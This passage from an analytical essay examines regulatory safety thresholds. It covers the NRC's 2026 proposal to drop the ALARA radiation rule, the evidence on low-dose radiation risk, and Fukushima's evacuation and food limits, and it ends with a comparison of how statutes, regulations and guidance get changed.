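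In the wider sample, 82 percent were interested in giving blood. Earlier research in New Zealand had found that men in monogamous relationships resented their exclusion, and that men who practised safe sex saw a double standard. No study has measured this stigma, but it may also have affected safety, because a donor who thinks a rule is unfair may be more willing to lie about his sexual history. The models' results are sensitive to such lies. It is still uncertain whether fairer questions make donors more honest.

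## Radiation dose limits and the rule to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable

Blood services could check whether a shorter deferral was safe by counting infections among donors. Nobody can check a radiation rule so directly, because cancers caused by low doses look like any other cancers and would be too few to stand out. For about 50 years, American regulators have dealt with this by assuming that every dose carries some risk and telling users of radioactive material to reduce doses below the legal limits wherever that is reasonable. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates commercial reactors and, together with the states, other civilian uses of radioactive material, proposed to drop the duty to reduce doses below the limits while still assuming that every dose carries some risk.

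### A model, a limit and a duty

People often confuse the linear no-threshold model (LNT), dose limits and ALARA. LNT is the scientific assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe dose. A dose limit is a legal maximum, such as the amount of radiation a worker may receive in a year. ALARA is the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", below the legal limits.

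A regulator could accept the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and still not require doses to be as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), if it judged the risk just below the limit acceptable. It could also reject LNT and keep a limit, since nobody disputes that very high doses damage tissue. ALARA depends on LNT more than a limit does, because if some dose were perfectly safe, spending money to reduce doses already below it would not improve anyone's health.

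The dose limits are bright-line rules. The requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) is closer to what Kaplow calls a standard, because an inspector has to judge in each case what was reasonable.

The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in tissue, and one gray is one joule per kilogram. The sievert adjusts this dose for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. American rules use an older unit, the rem, which is a hundredth of a sievert, and the millirem (mrem), a thousandth of a rem. For gamma rays reaching the whole body, one gray counts as 100 rem.

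A radiation worker in the United States may receive 5 rem a year. A member of the public may receive 100 mrem a year from a licensed facility, on top of the background. For comparison, the average American gets about 620 mrem a year from natural and human-made sources, according to Scientific American's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*

### From a dose to expected deaths

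The same article gives the NRC's estimate that an extra 100 mrem every year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. Over 70 years the dose adds up to 7 rem, so each rem adds about 0.05 percentage points. For a dose of *D* rem, then,

extra risk of fatal cancer ≈ 0.0005 × D.

The NRC's figures for emissions fit the same line. A person who received 10 mrem a year for 70 years would accumulate 0.7 rem, and 25 mrem a year would come to 1.75 rem. The formula gives 0.035 and 0.088 deaths per 100 people for these doses, and the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports the agency's figures as 0.04 and 0.09.

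The risk is much larger at the worker limit of 5 rem a year. One year at that dose carries a 1 in 400 risk of fatal cancer, and 40 such years would add 10 percentage points to the ordinary risk of 20 percent. When the NRC last overhauled its rules, in 1991, it set this limit so that the risk of fatal cancer from radiation would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. On today's estimate, the two risks are similar only if most workers stay far below the limit, because few industries have annual death rates near 1 in 400 workers.

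Under the model, the expected number of deaths in a group is each person's risk multiplied by the number of people. If 1,000 workers receive 1 rem each, their collective dose is 1,000 person-rem and the expected number of deaths is 0.5. If 340 million people receive 1 mrem each, the collective dose is 340,000 person-rem and the expected number of deaths is 170, although each person's risk rises by only 1 in 2 million.

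Many radiation scientists object to the second calculation because the slope of the LNT line comes from doses thousands of times larger than 1 mrem. An error that would hardly matter to one person becomes a large number of deaths when multiplied by 340 million. No one could check the answer either, because about 68 million people in the same population would die of cancer anyway. Still, if LNT is exactly right, the 170 deaths are as real as any others, however small the risk to each person. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, advises against predicting deaths by adding up trivial doses across huge populations. It accepts collective dose for comparing options, such as two ways of doing the same repair.

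### What a study can detect

Suppose researchers compare two groups of *n* people, one of which received *D* rem, and wait until everyone has died. If 20 percent of people normally die of cancer, chance alone makes the difference between the groups vary with a standard error of about √(0.32/n). For the extra deaths to be twice that size, the study needs

n ≈ 1.28 / (0.0005 D)² ≈ 5.1 million / D².

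| Dose to each exposed person | Extra risk under LNT | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rem | 5 percentage points | about 500 |
| 10 rem | 0.5 percentage points | about 51,000 |
| 1 rem | 0.05 percentage points | about 5 million |
| 0.1 rem | 0.005 percentage points | about 500 million |

Even a study of this size would find a real effect only about half the time. Actual studies gain some statistical power by comparing many dose levels, but lose some because people also differ in smoking, diet and work with asbestos.

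The longest-running evidence comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers estimated each person's dose from where they were and what shielded them, and have followed them for decades. In 2017 Grant and colleagues reported 22,538 solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood) among 105,444 people between 1958 and 2009, and attributed 992 of them to radiation. They found a statistically significant rise in risk even when they looked only at doses between 0 and 0.1 gray, or about 10 rem. Risk rose in a straight line with dose in women but curved upwards in men, which would mean less risk per rem at low doses for men. In an earlier analysis of deaths, published in 2012, Ozasa and colleagues looked for a threshold below which radiation adds no risk, and their best estimate was zero.

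The atomic bomb survivors received their dose in an instant, whereas nuclear workers accumulate theirs over years, which may give cells time to repair the damage. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) examines the risk from this slower exposure, using dosimeter and death records for 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States. Richardson and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2023 that 28,089 of them had died of solid cancers, and that the death rate from these cancers rose by 52 percent per gray (90 percent confidence interval 27 to 77 percent). At that rate, a career dose of 10 rem, which is 0.1 gray for gamma rays, would correspond to a death rate about 5 percent higher. Among workers who received less than 0.1 gray, the estimated increase per gray was about twice as large, but less certain.

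INWORKS had no direct data on smoking. If workers with higher doses also smoked more, the estimated effect of radiation would include some of the harm caused by smoking. Leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Studies of places with high natural radiation have mostly found no increase in cancer. The beach sands of Karunagappally, in the Indian state of Kerala, contain thorium, and some residents get many times the usual background dose. In 2009, Nair and colleagues reported 1,379 cancers among 69,958 residents followed for an average of ten and a half years. They estimated that cancer risk fell by 13 percent per gray, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 58 percent fall to a 46 percent rise.

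The confidence interval from Kerala is too wide to show that a dose is safe or even beneficial, as critics of LNT often claim. It includes a benefit, no effect, and a rise in cancer risk of 30 or 40 percent per gray, which is also within the range that INWORKS supports. Kerala is evidence against the higher values in that range, unless radiation harms Indian villagers less than European and American workers or the follow-up missed cancers.

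Some critics also argue from biology. Cells repair damaged DNA, and a small dose can make some of them better at it, so harm per rem might shrink at low doses or vanish below a threshold. A stronger claim, called hormesis, is that low doses improve health. In 2005 the French academies of sciences and medicine used reasons of this kind to argue that LNT probably overstates the risk of low doses. But better repair may lower the risk without removing it, and laboratory findings about cells do not establish how many cancers a population will get.

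A threshold could also be too low for any study to detect. If the first rem were harmless and risk rose at the usual slope after that, a dose of 10 rem would add 0.45 percentage points of risk instead of 0.5. A study would need millions of people to detect that difference. The survivor data and INWORKS make a threshold of, say, 50 rem very hard to believe, but they can't distinguish a straight line starting at zero from one that starts at 1 rem, or from a gentle curve.

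This uncertainty matters more for some rules than for others. A worker exposed at the annual limit receives 10 rem in two years, so evidence about doses in that range bears directly on the worker limit. Someone exposed at the public limit for life receives 7 rem, near the edge of what studies can measure. But ALARA makes companies consider safety measures that would spare a few people 5 mrem each, far below the doses whose effects studies can measure.

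### How doses fall below the limit

Suppose 20 workers replace valves at a plant every year and each receives 0.2 rem, which is 4 percent of the legal annual limit. Their collective dose is 4 person-rem a year. Temporary shielding that costs $8,000 a year would halve that dose, at $4,000 per person-rem avoided. Adding a robot that costs $30,000 a year would avoid another 1.5 person-rem, at $20,000 per person-rem.

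To decide which of these is reasonable, the company needs a price for avoided radiation. *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) reports that an NRC handbook uses $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars. At that price, the company should buy the shielding but not the robot. Since LNT predicts 0.0005 deaths per person-rem, that is about $10.4 million per death avoided, which is in the range American agencies commonly use for other hazards.

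If the robot's rent later falls to $7,000 a year, it costs about $4,700 per person-rem and passes the test. Doses that were acceptable the year before now count as too high, although the limit is the same and nobody has learned anything new about radiation. Zero-tolerance food limits tightened in a similar way when chemists improved their tests, but ALARA, applied as written, requires weighing the cost of an improvement before making it mandatory.

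The usual complaint about ALARA is that people stop asking what it costs to reduce a dose. Inspectors expect every plant to do what the best plant does, and managers don't want to explain why they didn't reduce a dose further. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the NRC's view that users had come to treat ALARA as "as low as possible". Ho Nieh, the agency's chairman, compares ALARA to a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule that drivers must go as slowly as is reasonably achievable. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that he also called ALARA a "moving target" for engineers who design shielding. They have to choose a wall's thickness before anyone has decided what is reasonable.

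The available savings estimates are surprisingly small. The NRC's draft analysis estimates that its whole proposal, including the end of ALARA, would save $9.53 million a year for industry, $704,000 for the agency itself and $244,000 for the states that regulate radioactive materials under agreements with it. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told the American Nuclear Society that these savings are "quite small" compared with the industry's operating costs, and that workers who felt less safe might demand higher pay, which would cancel out the savings.

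The NRC values each person-rem avoided at $5,200, so the total saving of about $10.5 million is equivalent to roughly 2,000 person-rem. If companies relaxed their precautions and total doses rose by more than that each year, the proposal would cost more than it saved. Under LNT, an annual increase of 2,000 person-rem would cause about one extra cancer death a year.

But the $10.5 million covers only part of the cost of ALARA. The NRC expects that existing licensees already comply with the new rule and would let them keep their present programmes, so many may save nothing. Its analysis also lists effects it could not put a dollar value on. Nieh expects the main benefit to go to companies designing new, smaller reactors, but nobody knows how many will be built or how much concrete ALARA would have added to each. Costs can be far larger when officials apply low dose limits to a whole district,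 as they did after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

### The order of May 2025 and what followed

The rule to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) entered American regulation in 1971. In 2015, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received petitions to stop using the linear no-threshold model as the main basis for its rules and to remove ALARA as well. It denied them in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), arguing that a company complies with ALARA by taking reasonable measures and does not have to reach an absolute minimum dose or use every possible method.

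On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, partly to help quadruple American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. The order said that LNT and ALARA lacked a "sound scientific basis" and made plants protect people against radiation below natural levels. It told the NRC to reconsider both and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which a company would have nothing further to do. About two months later Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, recommended ending ALARA and raising the dose limits.

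The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors and those of some contractors, acted first. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, citing "economic and operational burdens". Zhang notes that the department did this without a public rulemaking.

The NRC took longer and did not go as far as some people expected. E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half-century-old radiation standard* cited unnamed sources who said a draft would have removed LNT from the regulations as well. The proposal the agency released on 1 July 2026 kept it. The NRC acknowledged that biologists have found mechanisms that complicate a straight-line relationship between dose and risk, but concluded that no alternative had enough scientific agreement to support regulation. It also rejected relying entirely on fixed limits, because the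 evidence does not show a dose below which there is no cancer risk.

In place of ALARA, the NRC would require a "graded approach", in which precautions increase as doses pass set levels. Kriha and colleagues describe the main changes:

| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' annual limit | 5 rem, with special procedures for going higher | 5 rem, or up to 10 rem in one year if the total over five years stays within 25 rem |
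| Workers' doses below the limit | ALARA, plus training above 100 mrem and individual monitoring above 500 mrem | The same training and monitoring, without ALARA |
| Public limit | 100 mrem a year, or up to 500 mrem with approval | 100 mrem a year, or more with approval, with no fixed maximum |
| Emissions | Constraint of 10 mrem a year | Constraint of 25 mrem a year |

A company whose emissions caused doses above 25 mrem would have to consider ways of reducing them. If it showed that these would cost too much, it could propose a higher constraint for itself, below 100 mrem. Companies could also ignore projected public doses under 25 mrem when deciding on protective measures. At a public meeting on 10 August, NRC official David Garmon said companies would still have to monitor and record their emissions "down to zero", according to ASNT (2026), a society for people who test materials with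 radiation and other methods.

The public had 45 days to comment. Senator Patty Murray asked for more time, but Nieh (2026) refused in a letter ten days before the 31 August deadline.

The NRC had not issued a final rule by early October 2026, so ALARA still bound its licensees. Trump's order gave the agency 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish. But as of 1 September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the agency's schedule, listed 17 February 2027 as the planned publication date.

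### Clarity against the incentive to improve

The case for the proposal is mainly about predictability. The NRC argues that "reasonably" leaves too much to individual judgment, so inspectors can enforce ALARA selectively and companies cannot plan. In its press release, NRC (2026) added that keeping ALARA as a separate duty can increase costs "without a measurable safety benefit". But under LNT, which the agency has just reaffirmed, a reduction of a few millirem still has a benefit, even though no study could measure it.

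The American Nuclear Society, whose members mostly work in the field, has long supported ALARA as a balance of costs and benefits. It complains that in practice ALARA has come to mean minimising doses, which it says can do more harm than good. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, says in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that ALARA was a fair idea but pushed companies into ever stricter measures because people disagree about what is reasonable.

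The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, welcomes the agency's decision to keep LNT but thinks that decision should have led the agency to the opposite conclusion about ALARA. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the group finds "no technical or practical basis" for the change. Its director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, told Texas Public Radio that companies would lose the incentive to maintain the practices that have protected workers and the public.

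Lyman's worry is plausible because the worker limit is high. If it were the only constraint on doses, a company could lawfully expose a worker to a risk of 1 in 400 each year. Nieh expects little change at existing plants, and companies have other reasons to keep doses low, including lawsuits and recruitment. But a company that wanted to spend less on protection would have more freedom to do so, and the new allowance of 10 rem in a single year adds to that freedom. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, supports the graded approach but does not see how the agency can extend the annual limit without considering a worker's lifetime dose. She also fears that employers might reward workers for taking higher doses.

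A more practical objection is that the NRC could fix ALARA without abolishing it. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) suggests inspection guidance and explicit criteria for when to stop reducing doses. The NRC considered clarifying that ALARA demands only reasonable measures, but rejected this because it thought the same arguments would continue. It may be right about how its own inspectors would behave. Yet its proposal still lets companies justify or reject protective measures by comparing their cost with $5,200 per person-rem, which is very close to how ALARA was supposed to work. The NRC could address much of the complaint about ambiguity by writing the same figure into guidance as the point at which to stop. Martinez suspects that some of the changes only introduce "a different type of subjectivity".

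Committee to Bridge the Gap's *CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026) focuses on public exposure. The group objects that without the 500 mrem maximum, special public limits could be set at any level, and that companies could in effect raise their emissions to 100 mrem by filing the right analysis. These provisions do much more than remove an ambiguous word, and they fit badly with the NRC's assurance that its limits are staying the same.

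Some critics think the NRC changed too little. The America First Policy Institute (2026), a think tank aligned with Trump, wants a formal, time-limited review of whether a threshold or hormesis fits the evidence better than LNT. The NRC is not entirely consistent about hormesis. In its proposal, it repeats its 2021 view that there is no compelling evidence for hormesis, but in the part on emissions it claims, without citing a source, that cells adapt in ways that would reduce the harm from low doses. Bahadori thinks the proposal broadly agrees with current science, but he faults it for not acknowledging key studies that support LNT.

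### Whether the evidence moved

The strongest reason to doubt that ALARA has outlived its evidence is that the NRC, the regulator trying to remove it, does not think the science has changed. The NRC reviewed LNT between 2015 and 2021 and kept it, and Kriha and colleagues note that little new evidence against it has appeared since. If anything, INWORKS has strengthened the case for risk at doses that build up slowly. A presidential order was the largest change between the NRC's 2021 refusal to drop LNT and its 2026 proposal.

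The NRC could reply that experience of enforcing a rule is evidence too. If inspectors have repeatedly treated a duty to reduce doses within reason as a duty to minimise them, the rule's makers have learned that it does not work as they intended. This argument is fair and does not require any change in the science of radiation, but it does require evidence of serious waste. A saving of about $10 million a year across the whole country is weak evidence. The cost to new reactor designs might be much larger, though the evidence for that so far is mainly statements by designers and the NRC's chairman.

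If there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm, most spending on reducing doses below it would have been wasted, and LNT would be a regulatory false positive, a strict rule against something far less harmful than people believed. Existing studies cannot rule this out for very small doses. The case is therefore disputed, although the evidence still favors LNT at the cumulative doses that studies can measure.

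The worker limit, by contrast, may now be too high. When the NRC revised its rules in 1991, it largely adopted recommendations that the ICRP had made in 1977. By then, longer follow-up of the atomic-bomb survivors had pointed to higher risks, and the ICRP had just recommended a lower limit for workers, averaging 2 rem a year over five years. The United States still allows 5 rem a year. ALARA made this gap less dangerous because it reduced actual doses without a change to the limit. If the NRC removes ALARA, it will have to keep the limits themselves up to date, and it has not lowered the worker limit in the 35 years since the 1991 revision.

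## Evacuation and clean-up limits after the Fukushima accident

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors lost their cooling. About 160,000 people left their homes because of the accident. Officials came to use radiation doses, measured in millisieverts (mSv), to decide who should leave, when they could return and what food farmers could sell. One millisievert is 100 mrem, the usual American annual limit for the public.

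### The numbers Japan chose

The government based its first evacuation orders on distance from the plant. Oka (2020), in *Appraisal of the Measures to Avert Health Risks*, records that it ordered everyone within 3 km to evacuate on the evening of 11 March, everyone within 10 km early the next morning, and everyone within 20 km that evening. On 15 March it told people living 20 to 30 km away to stay indoors, and ten days later it advised them to leave.

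On 22 April the government added a rule that people outside the 20 km circle had to move within about a month if they could expect a dose of 20 mSv or more in a year. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher*, trace this figure to the ICRP, which recommends that governments choose a reference level between 20 and 100 mSv in an emergency. Japan chose the lowest value in that range. The ICRP had taken the 20 mSv from its guidance for nuclear workers, which drew on a Royal Society judgment that a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year was acceptable. A reference level is a planning aid, and officials are still supposed to weigh the radiation avoided against the harm caused by measures such as evacuation.

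| Measure | Level | Origin of the number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation beyond 20 km, April 2011 | 20 mSv a year | Bottom of the ICRP's emergency range | Trigger for a compulsory order |
| Clean-up plan, March 2012 | 1 mSv a year or less | Matches the ordinary limit for the public | Long-term goal |
| Most foods, March 2011 | 500 becquerels of caesium per kg | Health ministry's provisional values | Legal limit |
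| Most foods, April 2012 | 100 becquerels of caesium per kg | 1 mSv a year from food | Legal limit |

A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. The 2012 food limit keeps a person's dose from caesium in food below 1 mSv a year, even if half their food is contaminated up to the limit. On the same assumptions, the 2011 limit would have allowed about 5 mSv a year. Oka writes that officials did not investigate how much the stricter limit would reduce health risks or what it would cost.

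Dried persimmons are a speciality of the Date district. The fresh fruit was below the 2011 limit, but drying concentrated the caesium, so the prefecture asked producers to stop drying it. Raisins had the same problem under the Delaney clause.

### Doses received and doses avoided

The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, estimates that adults in the evacuated areas received average doses of from less than 0.05 to about 6 mSv in the first year, depending on where they lived and when they left. Some individuals received two or three times their group's average. For comparison, people in Japan get about 2.2 mSv a year from natural sources. In the most contaminated of the districts that the government did not evacuate, infants received average doses of 3.6 to 5.3 mSv, and adults received about 30 percent less.

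In its latest assessment, UNSCEAR found no discernible health effects among residents from radiation from the accident and expected none, according to the Japanese commentary site Synodos. This means any extra cancers would be too few to detect, though some could still occur.

These doses are low partly because people evacuated. UNSCEAR estimates that evacuation spared adults up to about 40 mSv, and spared infants up to about 500 milligrays to the thyroid, the gland that absorbs radioactive iodine. That thyroid dose is large, so evacuating small children from the worst-affected places was valuable.

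Oka used the data on atomic bomb survivors to estimate how much life expectancy a person loses per millisievert. The average is about 0.4 days, so 40 mSv would cost an average person about 16 days. The loss from 20 mSv depends heavily on age:

- about 26 days for a child under ten
- about 8 days for the average person
- about 2 days for someone over 50

One dose level for everybody therefore protects a child far more than a grandparent, although moving is usually much more dangerous for the grandparent.

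### Deaths from evacuation and displacement

Estimates of the deaths range from a few dozen to well over a thousand because they count different things. World Nuclear News' *The health effects of Fukushima* cites an early government report that attributed 34 deaths to the strain of the forced move. Callen and McKenna count about 50 patients who died during or soon after being evacuated without the medical support they needed. Murakami and colleagues report over 1,700 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture indirectly related to the earthquake, mainly through the stresses of life as an evacuee.

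The broad figure may include people whom the tsunami would have displaced anyway. But Fukushima had more disaster-related deaths than neighbouring Miyagi and Iwate, which had the tsunami without the radiation, according to *Risks and benefits of evacuation in TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station* (2022). About 90 percent of those who died were elderly.

Displacement also made survivors less healthy. The industry body JAIF describes a study that compared the rise in diabetes after the accident, mostly among evacuees, with the risk of cancer from radiation. For people in their 40s to 70s, the added diabetes reduced life expectancy about 30 times as much as cancer from radiation, even though the researchers chose methods that would overstate the cancer risk.

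### Three nursing homes in Minamisoma

The clearest comparison of staying with leaving covers three nursing homes 20 to 30 km from the plant, whose 191 residents and 184 staff all left within two weeks of the accident. Murakami and colleagues estimated how much life expectancy was lost because of the evacuation, and how much radiation would have reduced it if everyone had stayed until 20 June, when local hospitals were admitting patients again.

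Murakami and colleagues used survival records to measure the harm from evacuation. Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, had already traced what happened to residents of five homes in the city. In the three homes that Murakami and colleagues studied, the death rate in the 90 days after the disaster was about eight times the earlier rate. In two homes that did not evacuate, in the nearby city of Soma, it was about two and a half times the earlier rate.

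For radiation, they estimated each person's dose and applied cancer risks from the bomb survivors. Dividing their totals by the number of people gives the average loss of life expectancy per person:

| | Residents | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving in March | 58 days | Not measured |
| Radiation from staying until 20 June | 13 minutes | 3 hours |
| Radiation at 20 mSv | Half a day | 5 days |
| Radiation at 100 mSv | 3 days | 29 days |

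Judging by the homes in Soma, residents would have lost about 5 of the 58 days from the shock of the disaster alone. The other 53 days are still more than they would have lost at 100 mSv, the top of the ICRP's emergency range. Staff had more to gain from leaving because they were younger and so had more years in which a cancer could develop.

The comparison does not prove that the residents would have been safe if they had stayed. Medicines were running short, and nobody knows how many residents would have died by June without them. Murakami and colleagues did not estimate the deaths from a slower, better-prepared evacuation. They argue that planners could make evacuation much safer, and do not blame the homes for leaving.

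The 20 mSv level did not cause these deaths either, because the homes evacuated a month before the government adopted it. The government had told the homes to shelter, but their managers feared the radiation and did not know whether conditions at the reactors would get worse. The dose levels had more influence on how long people stayed away.

### Weighing relocation with the J-value

Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*, examined the long-term moves after Chernobyl and Fukushima. Their method divides the cost of a safety measure by the most that it would be worth spending on the life expectancy gained:

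J = actual cost / maximum justified cost.

The J-value divides the cost of a safety measure by the maximum worth spending on it, which depends on a country's income per person and its life expectancy. A J-value above 1 means the measure costs more than it is worth. By this test, relocation was unjustified for all 160,000 people who left the Fukushima area. At Chernobyl, where doses were higher, it was justified for at most 22 percent of the 335,000 people moved.

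The loss of life expectancy from radiation is fairly small because the average victim of a radiation cancer still lives into their 60s or 70s, according to PolicyBristol, a University of Bristol blog. The team's approach leaned towards relocation because it assumed the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and counted only the direct cost of moving people, not the harm to their health.

The team also compared days of life lost. According to *For The First Time, World Learns Truth About Risk Of Nuclear* (Watson, 2020), an article in a British nuclear trade magazine, the average loss was 37 days from being evacuated and would have been 19 days if everyone had stayed. The 37-day figure comes from 1,121 deaths among the 160,000 evacuees in the first three years, which implies that each person who died lost over 14 years of life. That seems too many if most of them were old and frail. If each lost five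 years, the average falls to about 13 days, and evacuation looks slightly better than staying. The two are equal at about seven and a half years per death. The comparison for the evacuees as a whole, though not for nursing-home residents, is therefore much closer than the headline figures suggest.

Watson reports that a group of history and communications scholars challenged the J-value method and some of the team's assumptions. The team answered in *Reply to Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson* (2018). One limit of the method is that its ratio of cost to days of life does not account for a parent's wish to keep a child away from contaminated ground.

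### The cost of the food limits

The J-value team found that food bans and clean-up were good value, but Oka estimates that most of the Japanese measures cost more than 100 million yen per year of life saved, and that some cost about a billion.

Oka's figures for the ban on contaminated vegetables in spring 2011 show how quickly the value of a fixed limit can change. The average contamination of the banned vegetables fell from 4,000 becquerels per kilogram in March to 180 in May, so each tonne withheld from sale prevented less harm. The cost per year of life saved rose from 8 million yen to 100 million, or from about $100,000 to $1.2 million at the exchange rates of the time. The ban therefore went from well below to well above the NRC's price of $5,200 per person-rem, which works out at roughly $470,000 per year of life on Oka's estimates of risk. The true cost per year of life saved in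 March was probably even lower, because Oka counted only caesium and the vegetables then also contained radioactive iodine.

### What officials knew in March 2011

In the first days, officials had to act without reliable dose measurements and without knowing whether the reactors would get worse. They ordered the 20 km evacuation on 12 March. The release that left heavy contamination north-west of the plant came three days later, when the wind turned and rain and snow washed radioactive material out of the air. UNSCEAR cites an estimate that about 80 percent of the radioactive caesium released into the air fell on the Pacific. With more onshore wind, the same evacuation would have prevented much larger doses.

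Philip Thomas, who led the J-value project, told The Japan Times that the evacuation could be called a "knee-jerk reaction", but added that this was hindsight and that he did not blame the authorities (*Fukushima evacuations were not worth the money, study says*, 2016). His argument is stronger against keeping people away for years than against moving them in the first week. By the summer of 2011, officials had dose measurements and could have asked district by district whether staying away was still worthwhile.

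Much of the harm came from how officials and staff moved frail people. Patients left without proper medical support, and carers at the receiving homes did not know them. A government could have avoided many of these deaths while keeping the same dose levels by preparing vehicles, staff and beds beforehand.

Residents also had reason to doubt reassurances about dose. Kai (2021), in *Lessons learned from 10 years of Radiological Protection after the Fukushima Daiichi*, recalls that several newspapers reported in March 2011 that the ICRP had relaxed its dose limits for the emergency. The ICRP's emergency range already existed, but parents who had heard of a 1 mSv limit for the public now learned that the government would not evacuate families at doses below 20 mSv. That figure came from guidance for nuclear workers, who are adults, choose the job and wear dosimeters. Parents could object to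 it without misunderstanding radiation, since Oka estimates that a child loses about three times as much life expectancy per millisievert as the average person.

### Going home

The government later used the same 20 mSv level to decide who could return. It divided the evacuated land into three zones. It prepared to lift evacuation orders where the yearly dose was below 20 mSv, restricted residence where it was 20 to 50 mSv, and kept people out where it was above 50 mSv. It reopened the first district in April 2014 and most land outside the highest-dose zone by April 2017.

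The South West Nuclear Hub, a British university research group, reports that about 85,000 of the 111,000 people the government evacuated had still not returned after four and a half years. *Forgetting Fukushima*, from the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites government figures showing that 23 percent of the former residents of nine closed areas had returned by March 2019. About half of the former residents of Namie and Tomioka said they would never go back, as did over 60 percent of those from Futaba. Fear of radiation is only one possible reason, because after eight years many families had jobs and schools elsewhere. Parts of the most contaminated zone were still closed in 2025, and the 2012 food limits still applied.

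### Planning numbers used as boundaries

The science of low doses changed little between the accident and the return of residents, so these levels do not meet the second condition for an outlived rule. The main new information was about local doses, which the government slowly used to reopen land. Researchers also learned more about the harm of evacuation. People had known since Chernobyl that moving a population could damage its health, but Murakami and colleagues were the first to measure that damage against the radiation risk.

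Officials' bigger mistake was using planning numbers for purposes they did not suit. The ICRP's range allowed them to weigh the danger of moving people against the danger of radiation, but a compulsory order at 20 mSv applied the same limit to nursing homes and nursery schools. The 1 mSv clean-up goal was not legally binding, but it made return harder to defend because families told that 1 mSv was the aim could reasonably ask why they should go back to a town at 10 mSv.

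Japan could have set a level of 20 mSv for families with young children and a higher one for nursing-home residents without rejecting the ICRP's advice, because both levels would have fallen within the emergency range.

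## Thresholds in statutes, regulations and guidance

The 20 mSv level for evacuation was international advice until the Japanese government made it compulsory by order. A threshold can rest on the same science whether it appears in advice or in law, but different people can change it, through different steps. In the United States, a safety threshold usually appears in a statute, which Congress passes; a regulation, which an agency issues under powers that a statute gives it; or guidance, in which an agency makes recommendations.

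### Who can change the number

Changing a number in a statute requires both houses of Congress to pass the same bill and the president to sign it, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. The last steps can be quick. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill that took pesticides out of the Delaney clause left its final House committee on 23 July 1996, passed the House that day and the Senate the next, and became law on 3 August. But a subcommittee had approved parts of it in May 1995, and the House dropped two disputed provisions, on local and tribal control of pesticides, just before the debate. Courts can interpret a statute, or strike it down if it violates the constitution, but they cannot replace its number with a more sensible one.

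An agency normally changes a regulation by "notice and comment". It publishes a proposal with its reasons, takes public comments, and then publishes a final rule that answers the main objections. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court then decides whether the statute allows the rule and whether the agency's reasoning is sound. Going from proposal to final rule can take more than a year even when an agency is in a hurry. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026), EPA proposed in June 2025 to repeal most of its carbon limits for power plants and published the final rule on 17 September 2026, and the repeal takes effect on 16 November.

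An agency changes guidance by publishing a new document, which can apply immediately, as FDA's blood guidance did in April 2020. FDA's 2023 version opens with a statement that it is "not binding on FDA or the public" and that blood centres may use another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. Courts often refuse to review guidance until an agency acts on it, because guidance alone changes nobody's legal duties.

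### How long each rule took to change

The delays below start in the year when a reasonable case for change became public. Choosing that year takes some judgment, and for ALARA the case is still disputed.

| Rule | Legal form | Case for change | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France's gold parity | Statute | 1933, recovery in countries off gold | Devaluation in 1936 | 3 years |
| Delaney clause, pesticides | Statute | 1987, National Research Council study | Congress exempted them in 1996 | 9 years |
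| Delaney clause, colours | Statute | 1987, *Public Citizen v. Young* | No change | 39 years so far |
| Clean Air Act permit thresholds | Statute | 2008, EPA's warning about greenhouse gases | Supreme Court excluded the gases in 2014 | 6 years |
| "No residue" of animal drugs | Regulation | 1995, Justice Department opinion | FDA rewrote it in 2002 | 7 years |
| ALARA | Regulation | 2015, petitions to the NRC | Proposal to end it in 2026 | 11 years so far |
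| Worker limit of 5 rem | Regulation | 1991, higher estimates of risk | No change | 35 years so far |
| Lifetime blood deferral | Guidance | 1999, nucleic acid tests | Cut to 12 months in 2015 | 16 years |
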